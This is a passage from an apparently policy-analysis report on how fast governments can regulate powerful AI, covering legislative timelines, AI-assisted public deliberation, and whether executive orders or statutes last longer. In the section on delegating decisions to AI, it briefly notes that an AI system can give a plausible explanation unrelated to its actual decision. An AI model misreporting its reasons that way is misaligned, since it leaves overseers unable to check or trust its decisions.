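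| California SB 53 | End of 2027 | No | Yes |
| A US statute at SB 53's pace, followed by 300 days of rulemaking | July 2028 | No | Yes |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | August 2028 | No | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Late 2028 | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2031 | No | No |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2033 | No | No |

If Lifland and colleagues are right and the AI researcher arrives in mid-2027, no new law passed at an ordinary pace will apply in time. Even SB 53's pace would be fast enough only if the AI researcher arrived in the last days of the year. If the survey's experts are right, every process in the table would finish at least five years before 2039, which leaves time to correct a bad first attempt. For arrival dates in between, whether a law is ready depends mostly on which jurisdiction legislates. A US state or South Korea could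 probably have new rules in effect by 2030, but the EU would have to move much faster than it did before.

The American estimate of July 2028 is optimistic. It assumes that Congress can pass a frontier AI law as quickly as California did, and it allows no time for drafting the rule, answering comments or going to court. If the rule took four years, the average the auditors found, it would apply in late 2031.

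On the shortest forecasts, existing laws matter more than new ones. SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the RAISE Act will from January 2027. Amending them could be quicker than starting again. However, the two state laws mostly require disclosure and give officials no general power to stop a model. A government that expects powerful AI in 2027 and wants that power would need an emergency statute, an executive measure under existing law, or a very short bill that takes effect much sooner than usual.

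Some rules can also be useful even if they pass after powerful AI arrives, such as rules on who may use it. And a late rule may still do more good than an early one that the next government cancels.

### Britain's decision to seek principles first

The British government is taking steps in an order that depends on having some time. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was getting close to being able to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes the agreement he wants from the G20 group of large economies. Under this "Manchester Compact", humans would keep control of AI, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public good.

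Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 and indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The government has given no timetable for the bill. The Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on social media, took 19 months to pass, and its first major duties took effect three years after its introduction. If ministers introduced an AI bill just after the summit and it moved at the same speed, Parliament would pass it in mid-2029 and companies would start to comply in late 2030.

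This schedule is reasonable if powerful AI is more than five years away, but it's hard to reconcile with the government's own warnings. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham quotes advice from the UK's AI Security Institute that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though the institute added that this was highly uncertain. According to Business Quarter, Burnham also accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit, which suggests that he doesn't regard the order as fixed.

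The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to legislate on frontier AI, although it points out that most of the leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. That is a good argument for starting abroad, since a British law could keep a model off the British market but couldn't stop a company in California from training it. But the committee also found that Britain has no statutory framework for frontier AI and no adequate power to halt a dangerous release, and that the AI Security Institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation to test their models. Parliament could fix those problems without waiting for other countries.

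*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the British government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Using a bill already in progress is quicker than writing a new one, and Parliament would still vote on it. But a clause in a cybersecurity bill will probably get much less public attention than a dedicated AI bill, so the consent behind such broad powers would be weaker.

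The international stage is also the one Britain controls least. The G20 works by consensus. According to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham called for global principles there. An agreement the United States would sign may be too vague to guide a British law. If the talks fail in November 2027, Britain will have lost a year of drafting time unless ministers prepare the bill while they negotiate.

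## Can public deliberation be made faster?

Consulting the public properly usually adds to the time that legislatures and agencies need. In the early 2000s, critics complained that the American system for allocating donated kidneys might be unfair to older patients, among others. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and doctors and patients widely praised it. The process took 20 years, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

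The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma. A democratic process should include as many people as possible, treat them equally and let them think carefully, but doing all three at once is hard. An election includes almost everyone and counts their votes equally, but voters may have thought very little about a particular issue. A small discussion group can be equal and thoughtful, but it leaves out nearly everyone. A government in a hurry will be tempted to give up either broad participation or careful thought. Whether it needs to give up either one depends on which parts of the process are slow.

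### How a mini-public works

A mini-public accepts small numbers in exchange for careful discussion. It usually goes through these stages, though the times vary a lot:

1. **Preparation and selection (two to four months).** The organisers settle the question and invite thousands of people at random. They then draw lots among those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region.
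2. **Learning (a day to several weekends).** Members read balanced briefings and question experts who disagree with each other.
3. **Discussion (a day to several weekends).** Members compare arguments in small groups, usually with a facilitator.
4. **Recommendations (a day or a weekend).** Members draft proposals and vote on them.

France's Citizens' Convention on Climate brought together 150 people for seven long weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. A more recent European Union panel of about 150 people was quicker, producing 23 recommendations in three months (AiSeek, *Citizens' panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience*, 2026). It finished in November 2026 after three sessions (European Commission, *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*).

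The French convention was in session for only about three weeks out of nearly nine months. Most of the remaining time fell between weekend sessions, because members had jobs and families. These gaps gave members time to read and reconsider, but in an emergency a government could shorten them by paying members to take a week off work. Recruitment is harder to shorten once the emergency has begun.

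### What exercises on AI have achieved

Taiwan has probably gone from public deliberation to law the fastest. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes a Taiwanese exercise on using AI to protect the integrity of information. In March 2024, about 450 people recruited by text messages to random phone numbers discussed the subject online in small groups. That July, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires online platforms to verify advertisers and can make them liable for losses from fraudulent adverts. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time of the exercise, has credited the participants with shaping these rules. But the government was already under pressure to act on fraud, so it's hard to tell how much the participants influenced the law.

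Companies have run larger exercises with less visible results. In 2022 one of Meta's Community Forums asked nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality, and two later forums on generative AI each had more than 1,000 participants (Landemore, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*). Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* reports a recurring finding that people accept many uses of chatbots if they are properly informed. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using such input was "very real", but that it was still working out how to do so. In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Oracle and other firms in consulting 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents (Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*).

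Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project had a small but traceable effect. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an AI model to follow. Researchers removed duplicates, reworded some principles and trained an experimental model on the result. Landemore reports that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on Anthropic's own principles. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, with help from a few outside experts and the model itself but not from the public.

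American exercises have also addressed government policy. In October 2025, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* compared the participants with control groups, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from other causes.

In May 2026, California invited all its residents to comment online on how AI affects their work. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* (2026) describes a second phase, planned for later that year, in which a smaller representative group would hold live discussions. This plan combines broad participation with careful discussion, but most people who comment would not take part in the live discussions.

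### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes their experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Most worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

Each member privately writes a short opinion. One language model then drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the leading statements. Members rank these statements, criticise the winner and receive revised versions. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

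To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups and made one member of each a mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for a winning statement, but they weren't professionals. The comparison also covered only first drafts, because the human statements didn't go through a round of criticism and revision.

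The machine reduced disagreement in one set of experiments, where the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. People who only read each other's opinions didn't converge. The machine's revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of about 36%, more than the minorities' average share of 29% in the divided groups.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. It met for an hour a week over three weeks and covered nine questions. But it left out expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. This is a serious problem for questions that people would need to learn a lot about first, such as whether to suspend an AI model. The experiments also didn't test groups larger than five or decisions that a government had promised to carry out. Participants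 had little reason to misstate their views, but lobbyists would have plenty if a real order depended on the outcome.

The machine saves little time for small groups. It writes a statement in seconds, compared with several minutes for a human mediator, but a citizens' assembly takes months for other reasons. The machine would save more time with much larger groups. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. If each step took 15 minutes, the process would take less than an hour. However, they warn that statements for large groups may become bland, and that people would struggle to check whether a statement reflected 1,000 opinions.

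Others object to the goal of agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted discussion to aim at consensus. This matters in an emergency because the most useful contribution may be an objection that only one person, such as a hospital manager, has thought of, so a government should publish the objections alongside the agreed statement.

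### Sending an AI instead

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back to the discussion. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested a website that removes most of this work. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and joins debates while the user is away. It writes an opinion, may propose a joint statement, and ranks the other agents' proposals. The user can correct any of this later.

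The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.75, on a measure where identical texts score 1, compared with 0.65 when the agent had interviewed the user about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the exact gap is uncertain. But longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive, which suggests that the agents' writing partly reflected the model rather than the users.

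Only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. The winning statements were vague. Two AI judges scored them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a government could act on them. An official who has to decide quickly whether to block a model needs something more specific.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious plan for democratic regulation "at AI speed". They imagine a company whose AI system obtains permits for a project that displaces many people before those people can respond democratically. AI representatives could negotiate limits on the company in real time, using a model of what the affected people value.

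Some researchers want to model people's values because preferences alone don't explain why people want something. In one method, a chatbot interviews people about what matters to them in a difficult choice. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one value instead of another, and their answers form a "moral graph" of which values should guide which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won. That figure is impressive, but these people had taken part in the process and weren't judging a decision that a machine later made for them on a subject it had never asked about.

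### Is predicted consent really consent?

A prediction that people would agree is evidence about their opinions, but they haven't consented until they agree. Even if I correctly guess that my neighbour would lend me her car, I still don't have her permission. Asking her would give her the chance to refuse for a reason I didn't know about.

A prediction that the public would agree might still help to justify a short emergency order when nobody has time to consult them. Similarly, a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would probably agree, because waiting could be fatal, but has to start asking once the patient wakes up. The prediction couldn't justify renewing the order a month later, when the government could have asked real people.

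Predictions are also least reliable where deliberation matters most. In the Habermas Machine's online assembly, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51% after discussion. A perfect model of what participants thought beforehand would have missed the change. A better model might also predict the effect of discussion, but officials would have to keep holding real discussions to check it.

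Elected representatives also guess what voters would want, but their votes are accepted as legitimate because voters chose them and can remove them. Edelman and colleagues concede that AI representatives that extrapolate from past preferences lack this accountability, and they want their systems to give reasons that people can audit. Users' silence is not a substitute for accountability, since the Habermolt users who never corrected their agents may not have checked them.

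### When may officials delegate to AI?

Legislatures already delegate decisions to agencies that know more than they do and may not share their aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses the American law on such agencies to suggest limits on delegating decisions to AI. Under that law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be explicit when delegating a question of major importance. Caputo suggests that humans may need to decide or closely supervise some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and military uses of autonomous AI.

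An AI system could, for example, research and propose when a model's abilities should trigger a full safety evaluation, and an accountable official would accept or reject the proposal. Like an agency, the system would have to consider public comments and explain its choice. Courts expect an agency to give its actual reasons, not ones it invented afterwards. That standard may be hard to enforce on an AI system, which can produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its decision. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings will eventually make an AI system's reasons easier to check than a human official's.

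These rules allow AI to do much of the slow work, such as sorting thousands of comments or drafting options, but they don't give it a mandate. Even its summaries need checking, because AI can obscure what people said, as Weinberg (2026) warns in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*.

### Consultation and binding power

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework measures how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process. The examples here apply it to rules for suspending AI models.

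| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Officials write the rules alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A panel gives advice, and officials use what they like |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The panel's rules take effect unless officials veto them through a set procedure |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | Officials must carry out the panel's rules if they are lawful and feasible |
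| 4 | Starts automatically and binds | Any suspension order triggers a panel with binding power |
| 5 | Also governs the process itself | Citizens' bodies decide when and how to hold panels |

Nearly all the exercises so far belong at level 1, including Taiwan's, since parliament was free to ignore it. In California, agencies decide how far to use the public's findings, because an executive order tells them to do so "to the extent practicable", as the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* explains.

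A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an authority could bind itself to a poor decision if the participants are unrepresentative or badly informed. A panel that has met for two days should therefore have less power than one that has met for two months, so a faster process will often have to operate at a lower level.

Landemore proposes drafting a global AI constitution quickly and correcting it later. Chatbots would ask people around the world what they want from AI and produce a draft within months. People would then revise it in live online discussions, and citizens' assemblies and referendums could replace it over several years. The first stage is feasible, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in a week. But AI companies would be running a consultation about their own industry, and Landemore accepts that the first draft would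 have limited legitimacy. The draft could also shape all the later discussions, so the assemblies would need the freedom to start again.

### Standing panels

The most promising way to save time is to recruit and train a panel before a crisis. Brussels already has a recurring citizens' climate assembly, whose fourth round, with about 65 residents, discussed digital technology in autumn 2026 (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). The assembly shows that a government can keep the organisation in place between rounds, though it isn't an emergency body.

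A standing AI panel might have 100 members chosen by lot for a year, with a third replaced every four months. Members would learn the basics in advance and practise on invented cases. After an emergency order, they could receive the evidence on the first day, question officials and the company on the second and third, and report by the end of the week. If such a panel had existed in June 2026, it could have reported on the restrictions on Anthropic's models by June 19, eleven days before they ended. No one has tested a panel that works this quickly on AI, so the timetable is a guess.

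The panel also needs a suitable question. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at judging values and acceptable risk but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. It recommends that assemblies set limits on emergency action beforehand and review officials' conduct afterwards. In the power-grid case, a panel could decide in advance how likely a blackout must be before officials may delay a release. During the emergency, specialists would estimate the likelihood, and the panel would later check whether officials had kept to the limit. Most of the slow discussion would then take place before the emergency.

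### Who would have to accept the result?

A narrow vote on a small panel is weak evidence of what the whole public would decide, because even with perfect random selection the margin of error is about 12 percentage points for 65 people and 8 for 150. People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who refuse. Size matters less when the panel's main job is to find good objections, because a single member can raise one.

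Whoever writes a panel's question has a lot of control over its answer. A panel that may only discuss how long to suspend a model can't say that the government shouldn't have suspended it. One remedy comes from Belgium's German-speaking community, where a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot picks the subjects for larger assemblies. It also follows up on their recommendations, which the regional parliament has to debate.

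Without a duty to reply, officials can ignore advice they dislike. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of them outright and the government weakened others. Ignoring a panel would be even easier in an emergency, when officials can say that circumstances have changed. A law could require them to publish a reply within a few days and explain any refusal.

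The hardest objection is that panel members have no authority over everyone else, since citizens didn't elect them and can't vote them out. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that giving mini-publics the power to decide would mean asking other citizens for "blind deference" to a few strangers. Choosing members by lot gives everyone an equal chance of selection, but not an equal say. A panel's report should therefore go to elected representatives before they vote on extending an order, and to the public at the same time, so that people who took no part can judge the arguments.

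## Do fast measures last?

Sending a panel's report to elected representatives before they vote takes time, but it is supposed to help the resulting rule last, because a rule that many people helped to make should be harder for the next government to cancel. The record on AI supports this only in part. New presidents have cancelled executive measures within months, but legislatures have also postponed and rewritten AI laws before anyone had to obey them.

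### Executive measures that a new president cancelled

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers of the largest models tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months later. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports routine, but never finished it.

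Some effects of Biden's executive order on AI survived. After he signed it, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration kept and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The AI diffusion rule lasted an even shorter time. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, a week before Biden left office, and could do so quickly because export-control rules don't need public comment beforehand. The rule limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy and required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and several governments that faced limits had objected loudly.

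Both measures ended because of the same election, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Biden also issued both fairly late in his term. An order signed in a president's first month would normally have almost four years before a successor could change or revoke it.

### Trump's order against state AI laws

In December 2025 Trump used the speed of an executive order to try to remove AI regulation rather than add it. Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that a president generally can't cancel state laws and that the order didn't try to. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with listed laws could lose federal money, including their share of more than $21 billion in broadband grants not earmarked for building networks.

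Bullock thought the threat to funding would have the most effect, especially on small conservative states with large rural populations. California and New York could more easily do without the money.

The lawsuits looked weaker. The order relied heavily on the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine that stops states from favouring their own businesses or excessively burdening trade between states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California animal-welfare law despite its large effects on pig farmers elsewhere, and Bullock expected the best-known state AI laws to survive similar challenges. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* adds that courts used to be suspicious of state internet laws because website operators couldn't tell where their visitors were, but companies can now adapt a service to each state.

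That second argument works better for some AI laws than for others. A company can give people in Colorado a notice that it doesn't give people in Utah. But a developer trains one frontier model for everyone, so it can't follow a training rule in only one state. Laws about training therefore depend more on the 2023 ruling that nationwide effects alone don't invalidate a state law.

A year later, the order was still in force but had achieved much less than intended. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law overrides laws like Colorado's, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission lacked the power to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group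 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces these attempts and notes that none was a statute.

A federal statute could limit state law in ways the order couldn't. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Those areas cover much of what California and New York require. In November Representative Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one does.

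### Laws that changed before they applied

Colorado replaced its AI Act, although as a statute it seemed to have the protection that Biden's order lacked. The legislature passed it in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Companies were to comply from February 2026, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state postponed the date to June 30, 2026 before replacing the law.

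Colorado replaced the Act within five weeks of a lawsuit against it. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the Act on April 9. The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit on April 24, objecting to, among other things, an exemption for algorithms meant to increase diversity. Another law firm, Proskauer, described this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the December order. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that a senator introduced the replacement on May 1 and the governor signed it on May 14, after votes of 34 to 1 and 57 to 6.

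Colorado's new law applies from January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days, and offer human review. Scace writes that the original 2024 statute required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination, whereas the replacement mainly requires notice. The main duties in the 2024 statute never took effect, while Biden's order applied for more than a year.

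The December order probably deserves only some of the credit for this. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that the governor had "reservations" when he signed the original law, and that legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025. The lawsuit probably added urgency to a retreat that was already under way. Durability and legitimacy can also conflict. The original law did not last, but the retreat from it had strong input legitimacy, since elected representatives of both parties voted for it almost unanimously.

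The EU also amended its AI Act at the last minute. The European Parliament approved the amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law firm Garrigues reports that the changes took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Those rules will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to systems built into products such as toys and lifts.

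The EU had a practical reason for the delay. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that businesses were worried because the technical standards and guidance they needed weren't ready. The amendments also made the Act stricter in places. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* announces a new ban on systems that make nude images of real people and a shorter grace period for labelling AI-generated content. So the EU's case is much milder than Colorado's, because the high-risk rules are still law, although they are late and may be delayed again.

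In both cases, the statutes were still vulnerable after they passed. Statutes seem most vulnerable in the months between passage and application, because companies already know what the rule will cost them and nobody has yet benefited from it. Legislators grant long preparation periods partly to reduce opposition, but these also give opponents more time.

### How long executive orders survive

Most executive orders outlive the president who signed them. *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents alter earlier orders, found that 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 were later revoked and 21% amended. It also reports that George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017.

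In *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), the best-known attempt to explain which executive orders survive, the political scientist Sharece Thrower analysed revocations from 1937 to 2013. She argued that an order's survival depends on both how a president made it and later political conditions. Orders made during conflict between the president and Congress lasted longer, which Thrower attributes to their higher quality and broader support in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*. She told the Hoover Institution that presidents who face a hostile Congress tend to moderate what they do. She also cites early evidence from the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige that orders last longer when government agencies spend more time deliberating over them.

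The 2017 analysis offers only fragile statistical support for slowing down. Lowande and Poznansky repeated it in *Executive Action that Lasts* and found that it had assigned 65 revocations to the wrong president. Correcting the errors changed little, but adding or removing control variables could reverse most of the main effects, including the effect of divided government. Disagreement between the president who signed an order and a later president was the most reliable predictor of revocation.

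Revocation counts can also mislead, because a revocation may only remove an order that was no longer in use, and an order that nobody has enforced for decades can still count as in force. In 1986 President Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, about 23% of all the revocations in the original data. The White House called them obsolete or inactive.

Lowande and Poznansky then did a simpler analysis of nearly 6,500 orders and found that presidents revoked 11% of them during the next full presidential term. The risk of revocation was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signing president's party had also controlled Congress.

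Presidents eventually revoked 21% of the orders that directly move, release or assign government property or staff, compared with 30% of the orders that mostly set rules. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled some military equipment from local police forces. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but police got almost nothing back because the army had already scrapped much of the equipment. The two groups of orders also differ in other ways, so the gap may not be entirely due to how hard their effects are to reverse.

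An official who wants a fast AI measure to last could use it to create things that are hard to undo. A duty to report training runs ends when a president revokes it, but a laboratory with trained staff is harder to get rid of, and a government can't take back test results it has published.

### Why some reforms endure

The most useful research on statutes is by the political scientist Eric Patashnik. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he compared major American reforms in the years after they passed to learn why some last after the politicians behind them lose interest. He concluded that a reform survives if it breaks up the institutions that supported the old policy and gives people reasons to invest in the new one.

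Airline deregulation is his clearest example of a reform that lasted. In 1978 Congress freed airlines to choose their fares and routes, and at the end of 1984 it closed the agency that had controlled them. By then new airlines had entered the market and old ones had rebuilt their networks around large hubs. Even airlines that had opposed the reform would have lost money if Congress had reversed it, and no agency remained to run the old system.

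The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did worse, although both parties supported it. It lowered tax rates and paid for this by closing loopholes. Congressional committees kept their power to grant tax breaks, and the taxpayers who benefited from the reform were too numerous and scattered to defend it. Congress raised the top rate in 1990 and 1993, and new tax breaks gradually replaced the old ones.

Patashnik studied a small number of famous reforms, and it's easier to explain why a reform survived than to predict which ones will. But his account fits Colorado fairly well. Developers and employers knew what the 2024 Act would cost them. Most of the people it would have protected didn't know they would benefit, since nobody can tell in advance that an algorithm will unfairly reject them. No company had yet built its business around complying.

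California's SB 53 has lasted better so far, but it is also less strict. Bullock describes it as requiring safety protocols that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. An early draft of the December order criticised the law by name, but the final version did not. Companies have little reason to fight a law that changes little, so SB 53's survival is weaker evidence of how to make a strict rule last.

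A stricter law could create its own defenders. The independent evaluators that the FRONTIER Act would license, for instance, would hire staff and build test facilities, and developers that had paid for audits might not want new competitors to avoid them. Both groups would resist repeal, even if the audits turned out to be useless.

### The PATRIOT Act and measures that outlast their reason

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Because it was acting in a hurry, it included a sunset clause under which 16 of the Act's surveillance powers would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them.

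| Deadline | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | Passed two short extensions, then made 14 of the powers permanent in March 2006 and renewed the other two until the end of 2009 |
| December 2009 | Extended the two powers four times, the last time until June 2015 |
| June 2015 | Let them lapse for a day, then restored them until December 2019 with new limits |
| December 2019 | Extended them for three months |
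| March 2020 | Let them lapse after the two chambers failed to agree on a renewal |

Congress therefore passed nine extensions of powers it had first granted for about four years. Some of the powers that became permanent were sensible, such as letting intelligence officers and criminal investigators share information. The main trouble was with one of the two that stayed temporary, which let the government demand business records. The NSA used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and the public learned of this only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. A federal oversight board reported the next year that it hadn't found any case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

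The sunset clause eventually helped. In 2015 critics in Congress could end the power by doing nothing, so its supporters had to accept a ban on bulk collection to get it back. But Congress had already renewed the power seven times before the leak, when most voters and many members didn't know about the bulk collection. A deadline gives legislators a chance to reconsider a power, but it's of little use unless they also learn how officials have used it.

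The reason for an AI restriction may disappear much sooner than the reason for a surveillance power. If weaker or foreign models can soon do whatever made a model dangerous, keeping that model off the market no longer protects anyone. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models was brief, which can be a sign that officials corrected course. A government should want a rule that is in force when the danger arrives and ends once it has passed.

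### The chance that a rule is in force when it is needed

A simple model can compare an order that starts soon but is easy to revoke with a statute that starts late but lasts. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that powerful AI arrives at a constant rate *h*. A median forecast of *m* years means a 50% chance of arrival within *m* years, which gives *h* = ln 2/*m* per year. A rule starts after *d* years, and governments then revoke such rules at a constant rate *r*.

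Two things have to go right. First, AI must not arrive before the rule starts, and the chance of that is e<sup>−*hd*</sup>. After that, AI must arrive before someone revokes the rule. The two events happen at rates *h* and *r*, so AI comes first with probability *h*/(*h* + *r*). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the rule is in force on arrival:

*P* = e<sup>−*hd*</sup> × *h*/(*h* + *r*)

Suppose an order takes about five weeks (*d* = 0.1 years) and has a half-life of two years, meaning that half of such orders are gone by then. A statute takes two years and has a half-life of 20 years. For a half-life of *L* years, *r* is ln 2/*L*, and the formula simplifies to 2<sup>−*d*/*m*</sup> × *L*/(*L* + *m*). If *m* is three years, the order's chance is 0.98 × 2/5, or 39%, and the statute's is 0.63 × 20/23, or 55%.

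The last column shows the case where the government both issues the order now and passes the statute two years later, assuming that what happens to one doesn't affect the other.

| Median wait for powerful AI | Order alone | Statute alone | At least one, if the government does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 62% | 24% | 78% |
| 3 years | 39% | 55% | 82% |
| 10 years | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The order is more likely than the statute to be in force when the median wait is shorter than about 2.1 years, and less likely when it is longer.

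The result depends heavily on the inputs, which are illustrative. If 11% of orders are revoked per four-year term, the average order has a half-life of about 24 years. That is longer than the 20 years assumed here for a statute, so such an order would beat the statute at every median wait. The two-year half-life is meant for a contested order on AI, and the main evidence for it is what happened to Biden's measures. The statute's 20 years may be too long. If Colorado is typical and contested AI statutes have a half-life of only five years, the order and the statute are tied at 39% when the median wait is three years.

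The EU delayed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months. With a three-year median wait, a delay that long cuts a rule's chance of being in force by just over a quarter.

The model's constant rate of revocation is also unrealistic, because most of the risk to a contested order comes when a new president takes office. An order signed in December 2026 would not face a new president until January 2029. If powerful AI arrives before then, the order is probably safer than the model implies, unless the president who signed it changes his mind.

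The model leaves out the quality of the rule. A statute that took two years may be better drafted than an order that took five weeks, and a bad rule may be worse than none. The model also leaves out the harm of keeping a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. With these half-lives, a mistaken order would last about three years on average and a mistaken statute about 29. A sunset clause would limit that harm but also reduce the protection. If the statute expired after five years without being renewed, its 55% chance in the three-year case would fall to 40%.

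The formula also leaves out enforcement. It counts the diffusion rule as fully in force from January to May 2025, when most companies didn't yet have to comply with it. A statute can likewise be in force but unenforced if the agency responsible for it has no staff.

The largest omission is probably how an order affects a later statute. An order could help by building a testing institute and producing evidence that legislators can use. It could also convince them that someone has already dealt with the problem, a concern raised in the North Carolina study, or provoke a backlash that makes any later law harder to pass.

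Suppose the same numbers hold and the statute would certainly pass without the order. With a median wait of three years, issuing the order first would backfire only if it cut the statute's chance of passing to below about 37%. With a median wait of ten years, that threshold rises to about 81%. With a median wait of one year, the order would be worth issuing even if it prevented the statute from passing. A government that expects powerful AI very soon can therefore risk annoying the legislature much more than one that expects to wait a decade.

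## What COVID-19 emergency measures did to public trust

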